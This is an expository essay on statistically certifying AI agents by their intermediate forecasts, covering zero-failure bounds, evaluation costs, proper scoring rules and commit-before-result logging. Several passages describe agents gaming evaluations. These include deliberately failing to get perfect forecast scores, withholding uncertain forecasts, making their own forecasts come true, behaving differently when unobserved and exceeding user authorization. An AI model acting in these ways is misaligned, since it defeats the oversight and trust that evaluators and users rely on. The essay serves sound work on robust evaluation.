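# Certifying AI Agents by Their Intermediate Predictions Instead of Their Final Outcomes

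## What it costs to certify an agent by its outcomes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person choosing each one. Developers usually test an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it finishes. Each attempt, however long, yields only one success or failure, so developers need hundreds or thousands of attempts to show that failures are rare. They might need fewer if they recorded what the agent predicts, judges and achieves during each attempt, and certified the agent on that record.

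A run by the coding agent OpenHands, described in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows what such a record can contain. The agent was working on a bug in the library edk2-pytool-library, where a function returned a path with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 it had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it changed one line of the source code. It spent the remaining 22 steps on further tests without changing the source code again, and stopped after step 45 with a patch that resolved the issue.

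An episode is one complete attempt like this, from the instruction to the end of the run. A step is one action, such as a shell command, together with the observation that comes back. The trajectory is the whole recorded sequence, including any statements the agent makes along the way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) writes it as alternating actions and observations, (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …). The first 23 steps form a prefix of the trajectory. The outcome is the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This run took 45 steps and its outcome was 1, which is all a conventional benchmark records.

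Outcome tests need a careful definition of success. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents acceptance tests for control software whose vendor keeps the internals secret. An episode fails if the software misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. If testers looked at safety alone, an agent could get a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

Certifying an agent means stating a bound on its success or failure rate, together with the probability that the procedure issues such a statement wrongly. A result such as "98 of 100 tasks solved" is only a measurement, because it includes neither a bound nor an error probability. A certificate might state that the agent fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, and that the procedure wrongly issues this statement at most one time in twenty.

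This kind of certificate concerns reliability, which means that the agent does the task nearly every time. Competence is a weaker property, which means only that the agent can do the task. Two common metrics distinguish them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). For an agent that succeeds four times in five on some task, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another try. Accuracy had improved greatly over two years of model releases, but reliability had improved only slightly.

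A trustworthy agent also behaves as well when nobody is watching, or when it could gain from misbehaving, as it does in the test. Counting outcomes provides evidence of this only to the extent that the test reproduces the temptation and the agent cannot tell it is being tested. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

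Even whether an agent stays within its authorization varies from run to run. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports 2,160 runs in which agents had to complete tasks without exceeding what the user had authorized. Agents safely completed the task in 75.7% of single runs, and in all three runs of the same case 63.6% of the time. If every case had carried the same risk, the second figure would have been about 43%. The lapses therefore cluster in particular combinations of agent and case, so a failure rate means little without knowing which cases it covers.

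### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails each episode with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to rule out failure rates of p or more can decide in advance to issue a certificate only after n clean episodes. If the agent's true rate is p or worse, the tester will issue it wrongly with probability at most (1 − p)^n. Holding that error to a chosen level α requires

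(1 − p)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The table gives the number of episodes a tester needs for three failure rates, and the larger number needed if the plan tolerates one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes with no failure | Episodes with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The middle column follows what statisticians call the rule of three. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n clean episodes put the failure rate below roughly 3/n. Drug regulators rely on it too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, and companies use it to bound the frequency of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

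A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7. A tester who sees one failure in 59 episodes can claim a failure rate below 7.8%, compared with 5% if there had been none. GS and colleagues calculate the same effect at 90% confidence, where ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The error probability holds only if the plan is fixed beforehand, so a tester can't keep adding episodes after each failure until the agent passes. A tester who wants to decide during the run needs a sequential test, which stays valid when the results are checked repeatedly.

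Good agents also fail this test fairly often. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% is well below the 5% limit, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure. A developer who wants a good chance of obtaining the certificate should therefore plan a test that runs more than the minimum number of episodes and allows some failures.

So far, this section has treated failures as interchangeable. But developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, and when they can, the kinds they haven't seen matter more. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that no earlier session showed. They sampled from about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045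 sessions on average to push the bound below 10% at 95% confidence. Showing that the overall failure rate is below 10% at the same confidence would take only 29 episodes without a failure. Bounding the probability of a new kind of failure took more because that probability started at around 15%. They had to find enough kinds to bring it below 10% and then show that it was below 10%, which takes many sessions when the true value is close to the limit. Li and colleagues add that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from failures that are too rare to observe and can do unlimited harm.

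### Billions of hours, millions of miles

Software engineers faced this problem decades before there were AI agents. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took as their leading example the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They derived that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours require a billion hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it provides nearly all of the confidence. Someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand,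 must essentially believe that before testing begins.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the returns diminish. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures was 1/22 of the total testing time up to that point. After 130 failures, it was 1/70. Testing exposes the frequent faults early and leaves those it seldom triggers.

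Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The distance required depends on how rare the failure is. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the zero-failure test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

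Most claims about AI agents today are at the easier end of this scale. Shi and colleagues, who aim to stop benchmark runs early, list the June 2026 cost of one pass over five benchmarks for three frontier models running inside OpenHands. The last column below multiplies the Claude 5 price per task by the 2,995 episodes of the 0.1% certificate.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,995 episodes, Claude 5 |
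| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 | $4,300 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 | $4,400 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 | $37,400 |
| GAIA | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 | $23,700 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 | $13,200 |

A price of $4,300 is small for a large company, but it rises tenfold with each further tenfold increase in reliability and also rises with the length of the task, and a developer pays it again for every new version of the agent. Comparing versions is expensive as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement in success rate takes about 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. At the SWE-bench Verified price for Claude 5, those runs cost $6,400 and $25,700 per agent. *Same Winners, Different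 Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, tried to certify which of several recovery actions was best. It found that 128 executions of each action were nearly always enough when the best action led by 40 percentage points, but even 512 were almost never enough when it led by 6.

Money also fails to buy the right kind of evidence past a certain point, because SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and not 2,995. Running each task six times produces enough episodes, but they are not independent draws from the work the agent will meet in use. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N attempts each as

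τ²/M + q/(NM),

where τ² measures how much the true success probability differs between tasks and q is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which would make the evidence look almost three times as precise as it was. Someone has to write and check the additional tasks, and the dollar figures above leave that out.

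### The proposed shortcut

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether indirect evidence could make up for missing test hours, and found that it mostly could not. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, its expected chance of succeeding again is 11/12. Estimating a system's reliability from that of its parts requires a correct model of how the parts fail together, and separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough. However, they were considering failure rates of one in a billion hours, and a developer who wants to show a rate of one failure in a thousand episodes needs much less evidence. An agent's log also provides evidence from within the run being tested.

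That log could provide four kinds of signal. Each would serve as a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. An outcome forecast is a probability, stated during the episode, that the agent will succeed. The OpenHands agent might have put this at 90% after its edit at step 23. A step forecast predicts something that the next step or steps will settle, such as whether the reproduction script will now print forward slashes. Milestones are intermediate states that a tester considers necessary for completing the task, which could include reproducing the bug. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone. Step grades are judgements of individual steps by a person, a program or another model, which might mark the one-line edit as correct.

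Using intermediate predictions could reduce the number of episodes needed from 2,995 to 100 if each episode provided the equivalent of 30 independent observations and each observation were as informative about the failure rate as an outcome. The argument for expecting such a saving has five premises.

1. An evaluator can score forecasts honestly. Proper scoring rules are formulas under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For an agent, this has to remain so over a long series of forecasts about events that its own actions influence.

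2. Good scores indicate good performance. An agent that fails nine tasks in ten and foresees each failure will score very well. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, had improved noticeably in recent models while consistency had improved little, so the two can move apart.

3. One episode holds many independent observations. In the OpenHands run, everything the agent tested after step 23 depended on the same one-line edit. Twenty successful checks of one repair tell a tester much less than twenty repairs.

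4. Evidence about steps converts into a claim about outcomes. A certificate has to name a failure rate for whole episodes, and some model must connect the two levels. The bounds of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, for instance, require that an agent in deployment never be more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, which the test itself does not check.

5. The link survives imperfect graders and agents selected for high scores. Li and colleagues show what the first half of this can cost. In their experiment the verdicts of a language model served as the true failure labels. When a cheap, imperfect labeller handled most sessions and they consulted the true label only for a sample, the number of true labels needed fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions needed rose from 3,045 to 8,943. The second half concerns developers who train or choose agents by their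 intermediate scores. They may end up with agents that are good at scoring well, and the old relation between score and outcome, measured before the selection began, need not hold for them.

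## Scoring an agent's stated probabilities at every step

Suppose the OpenHands agent had put its chance of success at 90% after its edit at step 23. The run succeeded, but it would probably have succeeded even if the true chance had been 60%, so one result can't show whether a stated probability was right. An evaluator has to score many such statements and average the scores. The scoring formula should be a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent its best expected score when it states the probability it believes. Ideally the rule should be strictly proper, so that no other statement does equally well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to 1952.

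Evaluators mostly use two such rules. Let p be the stated probability and y the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both are penalties, so lower is better. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of success, its Brier score is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and its log score is 0.11 or 2.30, respectively. The two rules differ most when an agent is certain and wrong. If it states 100% and then fails, its Brier score is 1 and its log score is infinite, so people who use the log score usually replace 100% with a number slightly below it.

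To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, let q be the true probability of success. A forecaster who states p pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only stating q minimizes the expected penalty. For the log score, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). This is negative below q and positive above it, so q is again the only minimum. The incentive to state q exactly is weak when p is already close to it, however. An agent that believes 90% and states 95% raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.0025.

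A penalty of |p − y| rewards exaggeration. If the true probability of success is q, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so it is always lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it states 70% and only 0.30 if it states 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the general result that the best report is 1 whenever the true probability is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. Developers who selected agents by this rule would favour those that claim certainty about every task they will probably finish.

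### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score combines several properties of a forecaster. Suppose an agent states one probability in each of 100 episodes, and that probability is always 90%, 60% or 20%.

| Stated probability | Episodes | Successes | Success rate | Miscalibration | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
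| 20% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.0005 | 0.0245 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.0085 | 0.0475 |

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each row, multiplied by the row's share of the episodes. In the first row this is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.005. (Meteorologists, who developed much of this theory, call the term "reliability", which here would invite confusion with the reliability of the agent.) Resolution is the squared gap between the row's success rate and the overall rate of 60%, weighted in the same way. It measures how well the agent separates episodes that are likely to succeed from those that are not. The third component, uncertainty, depends only on the overall success rate and equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is then

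miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0085 − 0.0475 + 0.24 = 0.201.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains these terms as differences between scores. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate in its row improves the score from 0.201 to 0.1925, and that improvement is the miscalibration. Stating 60% every time gives a score of 0.24, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.1925 is the resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score.

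The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Recalibration maps each stated probability to a better one, but *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that it can remove only miscalibration, so it can't help this agent. If a forecaster loses information when it compresses a rich history into one number, only a different forecaster can recover that information.

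The split is less trustworthy for real agents because they state many different values. If every value occurs only once, the resolution and uncertainty terms cancel and the whole score counts as miscalibration, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Evaluators therefore group nearby values into bins, but Siegert explains that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score of the original forecasts. Small samples also make recalibration look more useful than it is, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*. The 25% success rate in the table's third row comes from 20 episodes and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so raising the stated 20% to 25% might well make future forecasts worse.

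### What an outcome forecast should equal

An agent that forecasts its own success during an episode should state the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write this target as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

where Y is the outcome and H_t is the history up to step t. An evaluator could measure it by saving the state of the run at step t, letting the same agent continue from there many times, and counting the successes. If 80 of 100 continuations from step 23 of the OpenHands run had resolved the bug, q_23 would be about 80%, whatever the agent believed. The target belongs to one agent working on one set of tasks with one set of tools, and a new version of the agent has a new q_t.

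A calibrated probability of success rises when the agent finds the cause of a bug and falls when the agent deletes a file it needed, but on average it doesn't drift up or down. If the next test is equally likely to move it to 70% or to 30%, it should be 50% now. An agent that is sure it will be more confident after the next step should already be more confident. Forecasts that climb steadily in every run, including the failures, are therefore miscalibrated.

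Later forecasts should score better because the history contains more information. A forecaster who always states q_t has an expected Brier score equal to the average of q_t(1 − q_t). In the example, this average is 0.25 before the test and 0.21 after it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show in general that more information can only reduce this average.

At every step t, the average of q_t over all episodes is the agent's success rate, provided that episodes that have already ended keep their final value of 1 or 0. An agent that states q_t accurately therefore gives information in every episode about the success rate, which a certificate has to bound.

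### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues grade the whole series of forecasts with what they call the Trajectory Proper Score,

TPS = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y).

Here F_t is the forecast at step t, T is the number of steps, S is any strictly proper scoring rule, and the w_t are positive weights that add up to 1. In this formula S is a reward, so higher is better. The figures below use the opposite sign to keep all scores as penalties.

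The score is strictly proper for the whole series, meaning that the expected total penalty is lowest only if F_t = q_t at every step. Given the history at step t, the outcome is a coin flip with success probability q_t, so the proof for a single forecast applies, and stating any probability other than q_t raises the expected penalty. Because the weights are positive, these increases add up across steps and can't cancel. The proof doesn't require the steps to be independent, although dependence between them greatly affects how much evidence an episode contains.

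Raghu and colleagues' default weights decline linearly over the run, w_t = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)). If an agent takes five steps to fix a bug (T = 5), the weights are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

| Step | What happens | Forecast | Weight | Brier | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 60% | 5/15 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 2 | Fails to reproduce the bug | 40% | 4/15 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
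| 3 | Reproduces it | 70% | 3/15 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| 4 | Edits the code, and the test passes | 90% | 2/15 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 5 | Runs the same test again | 90% | 1/15 | 0.01 | 0.105 |

The run succeeds, so the weighted Brier total is (5 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01)/15 = 0.169, and the log total is 0.507. If the run had failed, the totals would have been 0.423 and 1.143. An agent that stated 100% at every step would have scored a perfect 0 on this run, so the totals mean little until an evaluator averages them over many episodes.

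The evaluator chooses the weights according to which forecasts matter. The default puts more weight on early forecasts because they matter most when someone will use them to decide whether to step in. Equal weights are suitable when every step matters equally, and rising weights when the evaluator cares about the agent's confidence as it hands over its work.

The weights must not depend on anything correlated with the outcome, as the length of the run often is. Raghu and colleagues limit their theorem to a fixed length, but in their experiments they calculate the weights for each run from its actual length. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success, and its successes take 2 steps while its failures take 10. The default formula gives the first forecast a weight of 2/3 in a success and 2/11 in a failure. The agent then gets its best expected score by first stating 79% instead of 50%, because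 errors on failures count for less. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the weights from the step limit, which is known in advance, and leaving out the weights for steps that a short run never reaches.

### Runs that stop before the outcome

Most test programs limit the number of steps, and a run that reaches the limit may have no outcome to score against. Dropping such runs leaves mainly the easier tasks. Raghu and colleagues ran an agent on WebShop, a simulated online store, with a limit of 30 steps. The runs that finished averaged 9.9 steps. The agent's average confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the runs that finished and those that hit the limit, so it apparently didn't recognise the harder tasks.

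Their exact solution replaces the missing outcome with its probability. If the run stopped at step Z, each earlier forecast receives the score

q_Z · S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) · S(F_t, 0),

where q_Z is the chance that the agent would have succeeded from that point. This is the score that the evaluator would expect after seeing the unfinished run, so honest forecasts still do best. It works only if the stop itself carries no information beyond what the history already contains. A step limit fixed in advance meets this condition. A monitor that ends runs when they look hopeless does not.

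Estimating q_Z means resuming the unfinished runs, which costs money, and many evaluators would rather count them all as failures. Raghu and colleagues prove that the forecast that scores best is then the probability that the agent will finish within the limit and succeed. An agent that would eventually succeed 80% of the time, but needs extra steps for half of those successes, should state 40%. If the evaluator asked for the chance of eventual success, the agent's honest answer of 80% looks overconfident.

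They measured the effect of counting unfinished runs as failures on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They took 100 runs that had reached a limit of 7 steps and resumed each up to ten times, and 87 runs gave enough usable continuations. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two thirds of the runs never recovered, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. For recalibrated forecasts, counting every run as a failure gave a log penalty of 0.469, compared with 0.574 under the exact method. For the agent's original, overconfident forecasts, it gave a higher penalty than the exact method, 1.925 compared with 1.287. Counting unfinished runs as failures therefore makes the penalty too small for low forecasts and too large for high ones.

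On the 163 WebShop runs that finished, the log penalty was 0.816. Adding the 145 runs that had hit the limit, counted as failures, lowered it to 0.657. This drop is weak evidence about the agent, since a constant, uninformative forecast improved by slightly more. The 0.816 is also worse than the 0.693 that an agent would get on any set of runs by always stating 50%. This is probably because the recalibration had counted unfinished runs as failures, which lowered the average forecast to 38% and made it far too low for the runs that finished.

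An evaluator certifying an agent can often simply count runs that hit the step limit as failures. If the user needs the task done within 30 steps, the evaluator should ask the agent for the probability of succeeding within 30 steps. The forecast and the outcome then refer to the same event, and every run has an outcome. The evaluator should also count as failures another 192 WebShop runs in which the test program couldn't read the agent's output, because a user would. Raghu and colleagues reasonably excluded these runs because they were studying scoring methods.

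### What other measures miss

Many studies of agents' confidence report other measures, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so an agent that halves all its forecasts, from 90% to 45% and from 60% to 30%, keeps the same AUROC. The halving doesn't matter for picking out the most doubtful runs to review, but it matters a great deal if a person must be called whenever the forecast chance of success drops below 50%.

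Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between stated probability and success rate. It measures only miscalibration. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a task with two equally common kinds, which have success rates of 20% and 80%. An agent that recognises the kinds and states 20% or 80% has a calibration error of zero, and so does an agent that always states 50%. However, the first agent has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second has a score of 0.25.

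Averaging the forecasts over a run and scoring only the average can penalize honesty. Suppose q_t is 50% at step 1 and moves to 70% or 30% at step 2. An honest agent's average is then 60% or 40%, but the best single forecast is 70% or 30%. The agent can raise or lower its average to match by stating 90% or 10% at step 2, which improves its expected Brier score by 0.01. Scoring only the last forecast removes this incentive, but lets the agent state anything before the last step.

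Raghu and colleagues ran experiments that show how large these differences can be. They asked the model Gemma 4 31B for a probability at every step. In StrategyQA, the agent answers yes-or-no questions by searching Wikipedia, and in Tau2-Bench it handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They then recalibrated the forecasts, fitting the correction on one half of the runs and applying it to the other half. The three middle columns give the average log penalty, and the last gives the AUROC before and after recalibration.

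| Benchmark | Runs | Success rate | Original | Recalibrated | Constant base rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84.2% | 0.569 | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.701 → 0.709 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58.3% | 2.642 | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.556 → 0.544 |
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | 44.3% | 6.351 | 0.679 | 0.687 | 0.623 → 0.611 |

On Tau2-Bench, recalibration cut the log penalty by 5.67 nats, or 43 standard errors, while AUROC changed by about 0.01. The agent had almost always stated a probability of 90%, 95% or 100%, although it succeeded in fewer than half the runs. Recalibration mapped these three values to 33%, 34% and 47%.

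The gap of 5.67 nats partly reflects a technical choice. Raghu and colleagues capped forecasts at 99.9999%, so a forecast of 100% before a failure added a loss of 13.8 nats. A cap at 99% would have limited that loss to 4.6 nats. The Brier score, which needs no cap, fell from 0.543 to 0.243, so the original forecasts were very poor by either measure. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the poor forecasts. The StrategyQA and HotpotQA prompts defined confidence as the probability that the task would eventually be solved correctly, but the Tau2-Bench and WebShop prompts specified only a number between 0 and 1, which an agent could have read as confidence in its next action.

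Recalibration fixed the scale of the forecasts, but they were still little or no better than a constant forecast, beating it by no more than 0.011 nats on any of the three benchmarks. Forecasts derived from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words did no better. These results come from one mid-sized model in one setup. The next section covers agents' forecasts more broadly.

### Forecasts that the next step settles

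All forecasts of a run's final outcome are scored against the same result. Suppose an honest agent states a 90% chance of success at each of 45 steps and then fails, as it should one time in ten. That one failure counts as 45 large errors. A forecast about a single step gets its own result during the run. If the OpenHands agent had forecast the output of its reproduction script, the actual output would have shown seconds later whether the forecast was right, before the agent made its next one. A step limit also does less damage to step forecasts, since it removes only those still waiting for a result.

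Philip Dawid set out the statistical theory for this setting in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He called the approach "prequential", a contraction of "predictive sequential". *Prequential Analysis* explains that each one-step-ahead forecast is compared with what then happens, and no observation ever contributes to its own forecast. *Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, adds the weak prequential principle, under which a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it issued and the results that followed, not on how it produced those forecasts or what it would have stated if events had gone differently. This suits AI agents because an evaluator can apply it without access to the model's internals.

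In one of their tests, the evaluator adds p_i(1 − p_i) to a running total for each forecast p_i. This total is the expected variance if the forecasts are right. Once it reaches a level fixed in advance, the evaluator sums the differences between results and forecasts and divides by the square root of that level. For good forecasts, the quotient approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For example, if the level is 9, a hundred forecasts of 90% reach it. If only 83 of the events happen, the shortfall is 7, and 7/√9 = 2.33. Good forecasts would miss by at least this much, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The steps may depend on one another, because each forecast already takes the earlier results into account.

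Dawid and Vovk also describe a betting test that remains valid even if the evaluator checks it after every step. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at the stated odds. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. In the example, a gambler who believes the true probability is 80% multiplies the money by 8/9 whenever the event happens and by 2 whenever it doesn't. After 83 events and 17 failures, this gambler has £7.44. This is weaker evidence than the other test gave, because the betting test has to remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

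Both tests concern the honesty of the forecasts, so an agent can pass them while doing its task badly. Dawid and Vovk also assume that someone other than the forecaster determines the results. But an agent affects the events it predicts and can sometimes make its own forecasts come true. A later section discusses this problem.

### Committing forecasts before the result

A forecast is worth scoring only if the agent made it before it could see the answer. The program that runs the agent's tools can enforce this by fixing the order of operations.

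1. Before the run, the evaluator writes down the questions, when the agent must answer them, the scoring rule and the weights.
2. At each step, the agent states its next action and its probabilities in the same message.
3. The program saves the message with a time stamp in a file that the agent cannot change, and only then carries out the action.
4. A program, and not the agent, settles each question from the output and records the result beside the forecast.

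Raghu and colleagues collected forecasts in a similar way. Their agent gave its reasoning, action, confidence and a one-sentence explanation before the tool ran. Step 1 requires questions with definite answers, such as "Will this command exit without an error?" The evaluator should also exclude questions whose answers the agent has already seen. If the agent ran the same test two steps earlier and has changed nothing since, a forecast of 99% shows only that it remembers the result.

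The scoring also needs a rule for missing forecasts. Raghu and colleagues skipped a run if any of its forecasts was missing, which would let an agent under test improve its score by not answering when it was unsure. Under the Brier score, a penalty of 0.25 for each missing forecast removes this incentive. An agent that honestly reports a probability q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so it can't gain by leaving a question out. Asking for forecasts may also change how the agent works, so the certificate applies to an agent that makes the same forecasts in use.

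### Why a score needs a baseline

On tasks with a 95% success rate, an agent could get a Brier score of 0.0475 by stating 95% every time, so a score of 0.05 is slightly worse than a constant forecast. This constant forecast is the natural baseline. Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the fraction by which the forecasts reduce the baseline's score. In the table of 100 episodes, it is (0.24 − 0.201)/0.24, or 16%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting vanishes as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is safer to make the plain score the agent's target and use the skill score only for reporting.

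A constant forecast can also be too easy to beat. Using a score for continuous quantities, Siegert found that seasonal temperature forecasts for Europe had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin when compared with the historical average, but 0.043 kelvin when compared with a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. For an agent's step forecasts, a comparable baseline would be the past success rate of the same kind of action, which the evaluator can calculate from other runs.

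This matters most when someone compares two agents. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations, and two agents working on the same task soon face different ones. An agent that spends its run listing directories can predict nearly every result and get a Brier score close to zero. An agent that attempts a difficult repair faces more uncertainty at each step and will score worse, even if it forecasts just as well and finishes the task more often. Using a separate baseline for each kind of action removes much of the first agent's advantage, because directory listings almost always work and predicting their success barely improves on the baseline.

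## What an agent's forecasts of its own success reveal

Proper scoring rules measure how accurately an agent estimates its chances of success, so an agent that usually fails can score well by giving itself a low chance. A developer who wants to certify an agent by its forecasts therefore has to assume that an agent that forecasts well also performs well.

### Three hypothetical agents

An agent that fails every task and forecasts a 0% chance of success each time gets a Brier score and a log score of 0, the best possible on both. An agent that can do the tasks could get the same scores by failing deliberately, which a later section discusses.

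A second agent completes 99% of its tasks but always forecasts a 60% chance of success. Its Brier score is 0.162, far worse than that of the agent that never succeeds, so an evaluator who chose agents by their scores would reject the one that almost always succeeds. Nearly all of the score (0.152) comes from miscalibration, which an evaluator who knew the success rate could correct by replacing every 60% with 99%.

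A third agent predicts its surroundings well but chooses badly. Suppose it can try to fix a bug by changing one line, which would work 90% of the time, or by rewriting the whole module, which would work 40% of the time. It knows both figures and always rewrites the module. Its step forecasts score very well because it correctly predicts the output of nearly every command, and its outcome forecast of 40% is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score for the outcome is 0.24. Changing the one line would improve that score to 0.09, but so would switching to a method that works only 10% of the time.

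An evaluator could find this fault by asking for a forecast of each option before the agent chooses, then running both options from the same saved state. Psychologists would say that the agent's monitoring works but its control does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring and control as a loop in which a system assesses its own progress and uses the assessment to decide what to do next. A forecast score measures only the assessment. The experiments in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separate the assessment from the decision by asking, in its own query, for the probability that a task can be completed. The answer has no effect on what the agent does.

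The premise therefore fails as stated, but a weaker version holds for outcome forecasts. Over any set of episodes,

(average forecast − success rate)² ≤ Brier score,

because the square of an average error can't exceed the average squared error. A Brier score of 0.01 puts the average forecast within 10 percentage points of the success rate. The always-failing agent's forecasts average 0%, and its perfect score shows that they are right. So an evaluator should read the performance from the forecasts and use the score to decide whether to believe them.

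Scoring an agent's forecasts of its own success doesn't by itself reduce the number of episodes needed, because the score requires outcomes, and an evaluator who has the outcomes can count the successes directly. The forecasts become useful if their calibration on some episodes carries over to others whose outcomes are unknown. Step forecasts lack even this use, because they concern events other than success.

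### When self-knowledge is worth certifying

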